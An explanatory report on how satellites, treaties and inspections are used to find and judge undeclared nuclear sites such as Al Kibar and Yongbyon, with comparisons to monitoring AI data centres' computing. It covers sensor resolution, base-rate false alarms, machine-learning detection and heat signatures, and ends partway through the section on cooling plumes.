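# Detecting Hidden Nuclear and Industrial Facilities by Satellite: The Al Kibar Case and Its Lessons for Monitoring AI Computing

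## What remote monitoring is asked to do

Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor that Syria built in secret near the Euphrates, in the east of the country. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before it ever ran. Satellites had photographed the building for years. Yet in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks states' nuclear declarations, said only that it was "very likely" a reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Firm confirmation came only in August and September 2026, after a new government in Damascus let inspectors watch the excavation of the ruins, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

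Remote monitoring means gathering evidence about a site without entering it, by satellite, aircraft, distant sensors or records. On-site inspection means a visit by people with the right to enter, measure, take samples and ask questions. Governments have used satellites since the 1960s to watch one another's missiles and nuclear plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them to look for large computing sites, to help police a future treaty on artificial intelligence. Whatever the target, people who rely on remote monitoring want to know four things: whether there is a site, what it is, whether it is operating, and what it is producing or, if it is a data centre, computing.

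### Reactors, enrichment plants and data centres

A state can make a nuclear bomb from plutonium or from highly enriched uranium, and each requires a different kind of plant. Plutonium comes from reactors. A reactor like Al Kibar is fuelled with natural uranium metal, which is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent the lighter uranium-235. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Blocks of graphite around the fuel slow these neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other uranium-235 nuclei and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and become uranium-239, which decays quickly to neptunium-239 and then, over some days, to plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb-makers want. A separate reprocessing plant has to dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically.

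A reactor's chain reaction produces both heat and plutonium, so the two rise together. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, estimate that the smallest reactor that could support a weapons programme would have a power of around 30 megawatts and produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. If it runs all year, that is roughly 0.7 grams for each megawatt sustained for a day. Anyone who knows a reactor's power and how many days it has run can therefore estimate its plutonium production fairly well, but the power is the harder of the two to determine from a distance.

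Enriching uranium does not require a reactor. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, to around 4.5 per cent for ordinary power stations or around 90 per cent for weapons. Modern plants do this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. A molecule containing uranium-238 is less than 1 per cent heavier than one containing uranium-235 (352 mass units against 349), so it drifts a little more towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many of them together in a cascade. All this fits into an unremarkable building. Göttsche and Glaser point out that a centrifuge plant requires little electricity and no cooling infrastructure.

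An AI data centre houses specialised chips, often tens of thousands or more at large sites, wired together to work on one job. The job may be training, in which the chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, or running a finished model for users. A common measure of such a site is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Nvidia rates the server version at up to 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Thirty megawatts, the output of the small reactor above, could therefore power about 43,000 of these chips, or fewer once cooling and other equipment are included.

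A running reactor and a busy data centre have some features in common from the outside. Both usually occupy large buildings, handle a lot of power, and have to shed heat continuously, into a river or through towers and fans. A centrifuge plant has hardly any of these features, so size and heat can't identify every nuclear facility. A data centre draws electricity from the grid or its own generators, through lines and substations that a satellite can see, whereas a plutonium reactor makes its own heat and needs electricity mainly for pumps, blowers and controls.

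A more important difference for an inspector is that nuclear work leaves particles behind and computation does not. Specks of uranium can linger for years. Environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil or water and analysing it for such traces, found uranium particles at Al Kibar even after Syria had bulldozed the ruins. Computation produces a file, which can be sent out of the building by cable.

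### Why each question is harder than the last

Establishing whether a site exists depends on having an image of the right place and on somebody noticing what is in it. Large sites are easier to find. Göttsche and Glaser consider a 30-megawatt reactor large enough to recognise easily from above, and note that several such reactors were discovered during construction despite efforts to disguise them. Small sites and stocks of material are harder to spot. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a previously undeclared Syrian site in August 2026, and that they went there because the new government had written to the IAEA about it in July. Uranium metal weighs about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, so the whole stock, packed solid, would fill less than four cubic metres. The ranking of the four questions from easy to hard assumes a large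 site. With a small centrifuge plant, finding it may be the hardest part.

An analyst has to infer a site's function from what is visible outside. The usual method is to look for signatures, observable features that tend to go with one kind of facility or activity, but buildings with innocent uses share many of them. Sometimes the analyst also needs evidence from inside the building. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the IAEA identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, as an enrichment plant by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs that showed centrifuges on both floors.

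Knowing what a facility does still doesn't establish why it was built. By September 2026 the IAEA was sure that Al Kibar had been a reactor, and of a type very efficient at making weapons material. But its head, Rafael Grossi, cautioned that the intentions of Syria's former government "cannot be judged", as Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

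A single satellite image rarely shows whether a site is operating. Analysts need a series of images and something that varies when the plant runs, such as warm water, steam or traffic. Al Kibar never started operating, so it produced no heat to detect. Even when activity is clearly visible, its purpose can be unclear. In February 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle movements at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, a site associated with uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The IAEA could not determine from the images what the vehicles carried, and Iran had just replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable" after the attacks on its territory.

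Determining what a plant is producing is harder still, because it requires estimating a quantity. Göttsche and Glaser observe that it is much easier to verify that a nuclear plant has shut down than to verify how much it makes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) concluded that one of the reactors there had probably been generating plutonium, but that nobody could work out the amount without knowing more about the reactor's power that year. Its closest estimate was "several kilograms".

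Enrichment plants are worse in this respect, since the same building can house centrifuges making power-station fuel or bomb material. Göttsche and Glaser describe a large plant that takes in about seven cylinders of natural uranium every two weeks and sends out four cylinders of fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. If the operator secretly made roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium in that time, the small container holding it might leave unnoticed, but about 60 per cent of one cylinder of ordinary fuel would be missing. Somebody who measured everything passing through the gate could detect that shortfall, which a satellite camera could not show.

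It is easier to estimate how much computing a data centre does than to determine what the computing is for. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy supplied to a site to estimate the approximate number of calculations, which might be enough to reveal a large violation. Energy data alone would not distinguish a forbidden training run from answering users' requests. They think that to detect unauthorised training, even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that log their own activity.

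### What a state must declare, and who may look

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspection for nuclear material. Each of these members concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, then reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agreement also covers what a state has not declared. One of the agency's three standing objectives under such an agreement is to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. An undeclared facility, in this sense, is a site that a state was required to report but did not.

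The original rule on when to report a new plant required a state to send preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so a state could lawfully build for years without reporting it. In 1992 the IAEA's board approved a stricter version, which individual states then accepted by exchange of letters. It requires a state to report as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) recalls the board's 2011 finding that Syria's undeclared construction and failure to supply information amounted to non-compliance, even though the reactor had never run.

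Under a comprehensive agreement alone, routine inspections concentrate on places that the state has listed. The weakness of this arrangement became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, even though safeguards were in force there. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires states to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more locations, often at short notice. In about 2022, 132 of the 177 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Syria still had none in September 2026, when the British statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), urged it to sign one.

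When the IAEA has serious doubts, it has a stronger tool, the special inspection, which it can request even in a state without an Additional Protocol. It may do so when it judges that the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine visits, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. Inspectors can then seek access to places beyond the usual ones, but they cannot force entry. The agency has to consult the state first, and if the state refuses, the agency's board can declare the matter urgent, find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards.

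National technical means are the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to check whether another state is keeping an agreement. They require nobody's consent. The SALT arms-limitation agreements of 1972 protected them by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's means of verification or using deliberate concealment against them. This worked fairly well because the agreements dealt with missile launchers, which are large and easy to count. Göttsche and Glaser quote the physicist Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that on-site inspection had been "vastly overrated", and that was a reasonable view for launchers. Satellites are much less useful for monitoring warheads, which are small and fit into ordinary-looking vehicles.

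The two systems also differ in who holds the evidence. An IAEA inspector reports to an international body under rules that the inspected state has accepted. A government that owns a spy satellite decides for itself what to reveal and when. The United States, for example, briefed Congress on its Al Kibar photographs in April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. The IAEA has no satellites of its own, so it buys commercial images and relies on open sources and what governments choose to share.

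### The main satellite sensors

Monitoring satellites carry four main kinds of sensor, none of which can image what is under a roof. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, and the sharpest commercial ones have a ground sample distance, the width on the ground of one image pixel, of about 30 centimetres. Thermal infrared sensors measure surface temperature by day and night, but with far coarser pixels. Synthetic aperture radar emits microwaves and builds an image from their echoes, so it works through cloud and darkness. Hyperspectral sensors split reflected light into hundreds of narrow bands, which sometimes let an analyst identify the material of a surface, such as the waste heaps of a uranium mine.

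## How analysts find and identify a site in satellite images

Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, divides satellite image analysis into four steps: establishing context, acquiring images, analysing them and assessing the findings. Analysts may change the order or do several steps at once, but starting with context helps them decide which images to acquire.

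### Choosing where to look

Context here means whatever an analyst can learn about a place from other sources, such as news reports, trade records, technical papers, maps and photographs taken on the ground. Usually the analyst already knows the site's location. The IAEA lists four routine uses for satellite images, three of which start from information it already has: checking what a state has reported, planning inspectors' visits, and monitoring sites in the nuclear fuel cycle. The fourth is identifying possible undeclared activities.

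Finding a new site often starts with a tip. In September 2020, after an explosion at Iran's Natanz enrichment complex, the head of the country's atomic energy organisation announced that Iran was building a new underground facility in the nearby mountains. According to the satellite company Planet, analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California searched the company's daily images of the area, found early signs of construction, and then ordered a sharper image of that spot. Before they looked at any images, they knew roughly where the site was, what kind of facility it was and when work had started.

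When nobody has announced a site, analysts can look for places that resemble a known one. In their chapter on remote monitoring in Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Glaser and Niemeyer describe an attempt to find uranium mines in North Korea. Researchers measured the light reflected by waste heaps at Pyongsan, the country's only known uranium mine and mill, and used an algorithm to look for similar surfaces elsewhere. They also compared North Korea's geological maps with those of South Korea, where uranium deposits are well documented. Such work produces a list of places to watch more closely. Glaser and Niemeyer expect the method to be harder to apply in a larger country.

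### Wide coverage against fine detail

A satellite camera records a limited number of pixels across its path, so finer pixels mean a narrower strip of ground. Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme whose images are free, covers a strip 290 kilometres wide at a ground sample distance of 10 metres, or 29,000 pixels. The commercial satellite WorldView-1 covers a strip 17.7 kilometres wide at 0.5 metres, or about 35,000 pixels, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. The two cameras record a similar number of pixels across, but Sentinel-2's strip is about sixteen times as wide.

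| Satellites | Type | Finest detail | Area covered | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | Strip 290 km wide | Every 5 days |
| Planet's Dove fleet | Optical | About 3 m | Nearly all land | About daily |
| Vantor's ten satellites | Optical | 0.3 m | Over 3.5 million sq km a day | Up to 15 times a day at a chosen place |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | About 5 by 20 m | Strip 250 km wide | Every 6 to 12 days |
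| TerraSAR-X, ICEYE, Capella (2021 figures) | Radar | 0.25 to 0.3 m | Scenes a few km wide and up to 20 km long | On request |

Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, says its satellites can visit a place chosen by a customer 15 times a day and photograph 3.5 million square kilometres a day at 30 centimetres. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so covering all of it once at that resolution would take more than forty days, even with no clouds and no other customers. Syria, with about 185,000 square kilometres, would need only a twentieth of one day's capacity, but the satellites pass over any one country too briefly to photograph it all at once.

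Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets* reports the company's claim that its next satellites will end the trade-off between detail and frequent visits. Vantor plans two separate fleets, one with 40-centimetre pixels for frequent monitoring, due in 2027, and one with 20-centimetre pixels for detail, due in 2029. Together they would provide both, but the trade-off largely remains because each fleet is designed for one or the other.

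The detail an analyst needs depends on whether the task is to detect an object (see that something is there), recognise it (tell that it is a truck) or identify it (tell what type of truck it is). Pike (1997), in *Resolution Comparison*, judged 10-metre images barely good enough to detect larger buildings and useless for vehicles. At 1 metre, an analyst can identify buildings and recognise vehicles. According to Pike, identifying vehicles is marginal at 50 centimetres and feasible at 25 centimetres. The best commercial images, at about 30 centimetres, are slightly too coarse to meet the 25-centimetre threshold.

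A finer guide is the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), on which American image specialists rated pictures from 0 to 9 by what an analyst could do with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* gives 2.7 as the rating needed to see the clearing of a large construction site, 3.3 for a reactor containment building, 3.8 for the towers of a power line and 4.1 for the security fence of an urban factory. Telling a bulldozer from a backhoe requires 5.2. One-metre commercial images generally rate between 4 and 5, and 30-centimetre images between 5 and 6. By this measure, a large power reactor is visible in much coarser images than its fence is, and pixels of a few metres are enough to detect it.

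Because sharp images are expensive, analysts combine them with coarse, cheap ones in a method called tipping and cueing. They monitor a large area with the coarse images, and when something changes (the tip), they search the archives for a sharper picture of that place or order a new one (the cue). Krawec recommends Sentinel-2 for the first stage. The method fails if the first stage misses the change, which is a real risk when the building is small and each pixel is 10 metres wide.

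### Noticing change

Watching a known site is much easier than searching a country. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an image of a 4-square-kilometre complex has about 44 million pixels, while covering Syria takes about two trillion, some 46,000 times as many. Someone watching a site also has yesterday's picture and knows which buildings were there and how many trucks usually park outside, so a new trench stands out. For someone searching a whole country, that trench is one of thousands dug that month, nearly all for drains, foundations and roads.

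Image archives help only analysts who know where to look in them. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes a missile base in Saudi Arabia that an analyst writing for Jane's, the defence publisher, identified in 2013. Specialists at another research centre knew of the finding but gave it low priority, and checked the site only every few years, when Google Earth posted a new sharp image. They later realised that freely available images from the Landsat satellites, with pixels of 15 to 30 metres, had shown dramatic changes there within months of the identification.

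An archive can also preserve a view that no longer exists. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) uses a 2002 image of North Korea's Kangson enrichment plant, taken during construction. Researchers did not publicly identify Kangson until 2018, when its roof already hid the floor plan from satellites. If no satellite had photographed the site in 2002, or if the image's owner had deleted it, analysts following the tip would have seen only the finished roof.

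Radar can reveal changes that an optical camera misses. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which is the returning wave's position in its cycle. If the ground sinks between two passes, the signal travels further and the phase shifts. Sentinel-1 uses a wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, and the signal travels down and back, so a movement of 2.8 centimetres towards or away from the satellite shifts the phase by a whole cycle. With a long series of images, analysts can also measure movements of a few millimetres, which shift the phase by a fraction of a cycle. Digging and driving rearrange the surface, which scrambles the phase from one pass to the next.

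Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* applied both methods to a uranium mine at West Mynkuduk in Kazakhstan. The operator dissolves the uranium underground and pumps up the solution, so the mine has no pit or waste heaps. An optical image showed some buildings and vehicle tracks but not where the uranium was being extracted. A map made from 43 radar images taken over a year showed where people had disturbed the ground, and measurements of sinking ground narrowed those areas to the probable extraction area. However, the analysts already knew that the site was a mine, and disturbed ground looks much the same in radar images whatever the reason for the disturbance.

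### Matching features and testing rival explanations

After finding a suspicious site, the analyst compares it with known types of facility. Krawec's example is the CFR-600 complex on China's coast, where China is building two fast breeder reactors. These reactors produce more fissile material than they consume and use liquid sodium as a coolant. She first worked out that such a reactor should be in a windowless concrete building perhaps 40 to 50 metres long, with a domed roof and a tall stack beside it, near the middle of the site. In an image from December 2022, the dome is visible mainly from its curved shadow. Four thin towers near it could hold argon gas, which keeps air and moisture away from the sodium. An image from September 2022 shows the outline of a reactor vessel in a building that still had no roof.

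The angle and date of each image affect what analysts can see. Walls are visible only in images taken at an angle, and low sun lengthens shadows. Krawec also advises analysts to mark each label as possible, probable or likely, so that readers can distinguish a measured dome from a guess about argon.

Krawec already knew what the plant was when she labelled its parts, because China's reactor project was public knowledge. At an unexplained site, an analyst has to ask what other kinds of facility would look the same. A coal-fired power station also has a turbine hall, a tall stack and a supply of cooling water, so those features are only weak evidence that a site is a reactor rather than a coal plant. A large coal heap would be strong evidence against a reactor. Missing features can also be ambiguous. Krawec warns that the lack of a steam plume at the CFR-600 does not mean that the reactor is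 idle, because sodium cools the core and seawater probably carries away the waste heat.

Analysts compared the new building at Yongbyon with other enrichment plants and found a closer match. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told its board that the building had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". Lewis and Lair measured a central hall about 95 metres long and 24 wide, surrounded by offices and support rooms, a layout and size similar to Kangson's. The first two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long inside, as are the original ones at Kahuta in Pakistan. Kahuta's director, A. Q. Khan, supplied North Korea with centrifuges in the 1990s. The new hall's location inside a nuclear complex and its similar length to Kahuta's halls make it harder to explain as an ordinary factory, although the layout alone would fit almost any factory.

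This still did not prove that the building was for enrichment. CSIS, a Washington think tank, agreed that it might expand North Korea's enrichment but wrote that confirming its use would require further information. The building's dimensions were also not enough to determine its capacity. Lewis and Lair calculated that the hall could produce 73, 85 or 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, depending on how tightly North Korea packed the centrifuges. They assumed one floor of centrifuges for all three figures, but the photographs that later helped the IAEA identify the building showed two.

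### Why a search produces mostly false alarms

The more common a feature is at the kind of site an analyst is looking for, compared with other sites, the stronger the evidence it provides. In a search for a secret plant, even very strong evidence may not be enough, because the base rate, the share of all candidate sites that really are secret plants, is tiny.

Suppose that a country has 100,000 candidate buildings and one of them is a hidden nuclear facility. A test has 99 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags a real facility 99 times in 100, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it flags one innocent building in 100. It will almost certainly flag the hidden facility. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 innocent buildings. The chance that any one flagged building is the right one is therefore

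0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

The probability that a flagged building is a hidden facility is about 0.1 per cent, though someone who hears that the test is "99 per cent accurate" may well assume it is 99 per cent.

A second test of the same quality, if it is independent of the first, removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and leaves about ten. There is a 98 per cent chance that both tests flag the hidden facility. A building flagged by both has about a 9 per cent chance of being that facility. If a third such test also flags the building, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, and each positive result multiplies them by 99.

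A tip achieves the same result in a single step. If an informant narrows the search to 20 buildings, one of which is the facility, the odds for each building start at 1 to 19. If a single test then flags a building, the chance that it is the facility rises to about 84 per cent. The camera and the analyst are no better than before, but there are far fewer other buildings to flag by mistake.

Real tests are seldom independent, because whatever caused an error in the first is usually still present in the second. If a computer program flags a furniture factory for its long hall, guarded fence and rooftop cooling units, another program trained on similar pictures will probably flag it too. A human analyst looking at the same image may do the same, especially after hearing what the program found. If half of the 1,000 false alarms also pass the second test, 500 remain, and the chance that a flagged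 site is real rises only from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent. A different kind of evidence, such as purchasing records or a soil sample, is more useful than another opinion on the same picture. Two tests can also miss the same site, since a roof that hides it from one camera will hide it from the next.

Automated searching can still save analysts time. If each building takes ten minutes, one analyst could check the 1,000 flagged buildings in about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, while checking all 100,000 would take about eight years. But the search only produces a list of places for somebody to examine. The calculation also assumes that there is a facility to find. In a country with none, the same test would still flag 1,000 buildings.

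### What machine learning has achieved

Glaser and Niemeyer wrote in 2021 that satellites were already producing more pictures than people could examine, so computers would have to pick out the scenes worth human attention. They added that a program usually learns from large numbers of examples, and very few examples exist for some kinds of nuclear site. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) reports that 202 pictures of 185 nuclear power plants remained after the researchers discarded blurred and poor images. Those 185 are most of the plants in the world, so the researchers tried generating artificial images, placing invented plants in deserts or winter landscapes. By contrast, *WINSO* (2026), a collection for training programs to find wind turbines and solar panels, has 10,962 images covering at least 71,600 square kilometres. Secret plutonium reactors are much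 rarer than power plants, and a program trained to look for a power station's cooling towers may miss a reactor that has none.

Early work concentrated on well-known plants. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *The Applicability of Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks to Detecting Facilities*, describe a classifier that Idaho National Laboratory built for known American nuclear power stations. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, trained a program to outline buildings at nuclear complexes. It extracted most of the relevant structures, with some false positives, and they expect it to save analysts a lot of work. The program helps more with mapping a site than with identifying one, because an outline doesn't show what a building is for.

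General-purpose AI models have since made the shortage of examples less important. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested a method that needs no training pictures of the target. A language model describes the parts each type of facility should have, with warnings about lookalikes. A second model that can read images then answers yes-or-no questions about those parts, first for the whole site and then for a close-up. The program averages the answers and picks the type with the highest score. The test used images of 800 sites in the United States, India and China, with pixels about half a metre across. The sites were 180 steelworks, 180 coal or other thermal power stations, 159 oil refineries, 158 sewage works, 74 nuclear power plants and 49 liquefied-gas terminals.

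The results are given as macro-F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of sites given a label that are really of that type) with recall (the share of sites of that type that are given the label), as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro-F1 averages this over the six types, so the 74 nuclear plants count as much as the 180 steelworks. The method scored 80 per cent with Gemma 4, an open model, and about 96 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong result for a system that had never trained on these sites.

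Mondal and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on Gemma's answers. These scored about 85 per cent when trained and tested within the same country, but only 68 per cent when trained on two countries and tested on the third. Anyone searching a secretive country for an undeclared plant is in the second situation. Gemma's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its reliability. It was at least 90 per cent in nearly 99 per cent of 35,200 answers, so it could not be used to separate strong evidence from weak. The researchers had to calculate a score from the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

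Most importantly, the program was sorting sites already identified from government records, and each picture showed one of the six types. None showed schools, warehouses or empty fields, so the 96 per cent cannot be used as the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate in the calculation above. To measure those, somebody would have to run the method over a whole region, count everything it flagged and find out what each building was.

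The sites were also not disguised. When the researchers digitally erased one characteristic part from each image, the score for the correct type fell by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and when they erased three, it fell by 0.43. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) write that fully automatic detection of nuclear sites remains difficult because the sites can be deliberately disguised, even though early attempts to combine AI with thermal images have shown promise.

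### Roofs, tunnels and ordinary-looking buildings

At Yongbyon, the inside of the building was visible to satellites for a few months at most. CSIS dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes an image from 30 March 2025 in which the pillars and roof trusses were already up, but the layout of the hall and offices was still visible. By 10 April, in the image that Lewis and Lair used, a roof covered the central hall. Satellites could still photograph equipment outside the building, and CSIS later listed generators, fuel tanks and cooling units there. These suggest that something in the building needs reliable power and gives off heat. They don't distinguish centrifuges from other machinery, and sharper images wouldn't show what is under the roof.

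Analysts can study a tunnel site by looking at its entrances, its roads and the heap of excavated rock, and can estimate from the heap how much space has been dug. Radar may add some detail. Open Nuclear Network examined Sentinel-1 radar images of the mountain near Natanz now known as Pickaxe Mountain, using about 200 images from each of two viewing directions, taken between 2014 and 2022. The ground directly above the tunnel entrances began to deform faster in late 2020 and early 2021, when the digging started. The measurements supported the date and place of the work but could not show whether Iran meant to enrich uranium there or to assemble centrifuges. That question was still open six years after the announcement. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, which summarises a September 2026 CSIS study of the site, mentions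 both nuclear-related activities and centrifuge assembly.

An ordinary-looking building can be even harder to identify than a tunnel into a mountain, because nothing about it makes analysts wonder what needs so much protection. Open Nuclear Network says enrichment plants are generally difficult to distinguish from other industrial plants by remote sensing alone. Glaser and Niemeyer think that a small reprocessing plant could also look identical to other industrial plants, and that a warhead store might have no distinguishing feature except perhaps a security fence, which banks, prisons and warehouses also have.

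## Heat, electricity and emissions as signs of activity

A roof hides machinery from a satellite camera, but the energy the machinery uses still leaves the building. Energy is conserved, so a data centre that takes in 30 megawatts of electricity and stores none of it must release 30 megawatts. Almost all of this is heat, since the signals in its cables carry negligible energy. A nuclear power station turns about a third of its reactor's heat into electricity and discards the rest. A reactor that only makes plutonium generates no electricity, so nearly all its heat ends up in the air or in water.

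Heat is the most general sign that a large plant is running. Analysts can also trace the electricity going into it, or look for gases and particles that some nuclear plants release.

### Measuring temperature from orbit

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more. Each square metre radiates εσT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴) and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Warming a surface at about 27 °C by 1 °C adds roughly 6 watts per square metre. Thermal infrared sensors usually measure this radiation at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which pass through clear air. These wavelengths are about 20 times as long as those of visible light, so a thermal camera would need a mirror about 20 times as wide to record the same detail as a visible-light camera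 at the same height.

Analysts mostly look for an apparent temperature difference between a building and its surroundings, but machinery is only one possible cause. Sunshine heats a dark roof more than the grass beside it, so an empty warehouse can look hot at noon. Night images avoid most of this effect, although concrete stays warm longer than thin metal. Cold ground in winter makes a warm building stand out, but wind cools the roof, and cloud blocks the view. Materials also differ in emissivity, and a difference of 1.3 per cent makes two surfaces at the same temperature appear about 1 K apart. Comparing images from a still day and a windy one helps, because wind reduces a real temperature difference but does not change emissivity.

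Whether a satellite can detect this heat often depends on the size of its pixels. For example, a roof might measure 20 metres by 20 and be 20 K warmer than the ground around it. Landsat 8 has thermal pixels 100 metres wide, so the roof fills 400 of a pixel's 10,000 square metres, or 4 per cent. The pixel records the average of the roof and its surroundings, which is only about 0.8 K warmer than the ground (4 per cent of 20 K). If the roof is split evenly among four pixels, each is only 0.2 K warmer. With pixels 3.5 metres wide, the same roof would cover the area of more than 30 pixels, and most of them would show the full 20 K.

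According to Göttsche and Glaser's 2021 book, commercial thermal sensors with finer resolution were not expected for some time. In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a satellite with 3.5-metre thermal pixels, but the satellite failed within months.

A hot roof is a poor measure of a plant's power, even in a sharp image, because most of the heat leaves through the cooling system. The roof in this example radiates about 50 kilowatts more than the same area of ground, whereas a 30-megawatt plant has to shed more than 500 times as much.

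### Rivers, ponds and cooling towers

If a plant releases heat at a rate P into a river with a flow of Q cubic metres a second, the fully mixed river warms by

ΔT = P ÷ (ρcQ),

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) and c is its heat capacity (about 4,200 joules per kilogram per kelvin). A 25-megawatt reactor, about the size usually attributed to Al Kibar, would warm a river flowing at 500 cubic metres a second by

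25,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,200 × 500) ≈ 0.012 K.

Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, give the smallest temperature difference that satellites of the time could detect. It was 0.5 to 1 K for Landsat-5 and Landsat-7, whose thermal pixels were 120 and 60 metres wide, and 0.2 K for ASTER, an American-Japanese sensor with 90-metre pixels. The temperature rise of the mixed river in the example is about one-seventeenth of what ASTER could detect.

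The water is much warmer near the outlet. If the plant pumps one cubic metre of water a second through its cooling system, the water leaves about 6 K hotter than it enters. Whether a satellite can detect this depends on how large the warm patch is before it mixes with the rest of the river. A reactor does not warm the river until it starts operating, and the one at Al Kibar had not started.

Large reactors are far easier to detect. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, an aircraft's thermal camera recorded streams of hot water about 4 kilometres long from two reactors of more than 2,500 megawatts each. At Ozersk, a Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, Landsat-5 images showed a plume in the neighbouring lake up to 10 K warmer than the rest of the water in 1987 and up to 15 K warmer in 1993. All five plutonium reactors there had reportedly shut down by the end of 1990, so Zhang and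 von Hippel presume that the 1993 plume came from reactors making tritium, another material used in bombs. The plume was good evidence that a reactor was running, but it did not show what the reactor was making.

A large enough river can dilute a reactor's heat until a satellite can't detect it. Three underground reactors near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, had a combined power of up to 6,000 megawatts and discharged heat into the Yenisei, which carries thousands of cubic metres of water a second. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that, with perfect mixing, even this much heat might have warmed the river too little for ASTER to detect.

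Some plants use an artificial pond instead, and its size gives a rough limit on their power. For a pond of area A,

A ÷ P = ln r ÷ (K ΔT),

where ΔT is how much the water cools between the plant's outlet and its intake, and K is the rate at which the surface loses heat. To find r, compare the water at the outlet and at the intake with the temperature the pond would have if the plant were off, and divide the first excess by the second. With typical values (K = 30 watts per square metre per kelvin, ΔT = 10 K, r = 3), each 1,000 megawatts of heat needs about 3.7 square kilometres. The pond at Chernobyl covers about 20, which roughly fits the four large reactors that once stood there. A 30-megawatt reactor would need only 0.11 square kilometres, about 15 football pitches.

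The white plume from a cooling tower is a sign of activity that an ordinary optical camera can record. Most cooling towers cool water by evaporating some of it, and the moisture condenses into a plume as the air leaves the tower. An American spy satellite photographed such plumes in September 1971 over the towers of two plutonium reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, at a resolution of about 1.8 metres. The plume's length depends heavily on the weather. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that on a 20 °C day, the plume from one of these towers would be 50 to 500 metres long at 80 per cent humidity and 20 to 200 metres long at 50 per cent, depending on how turbulent the air is.

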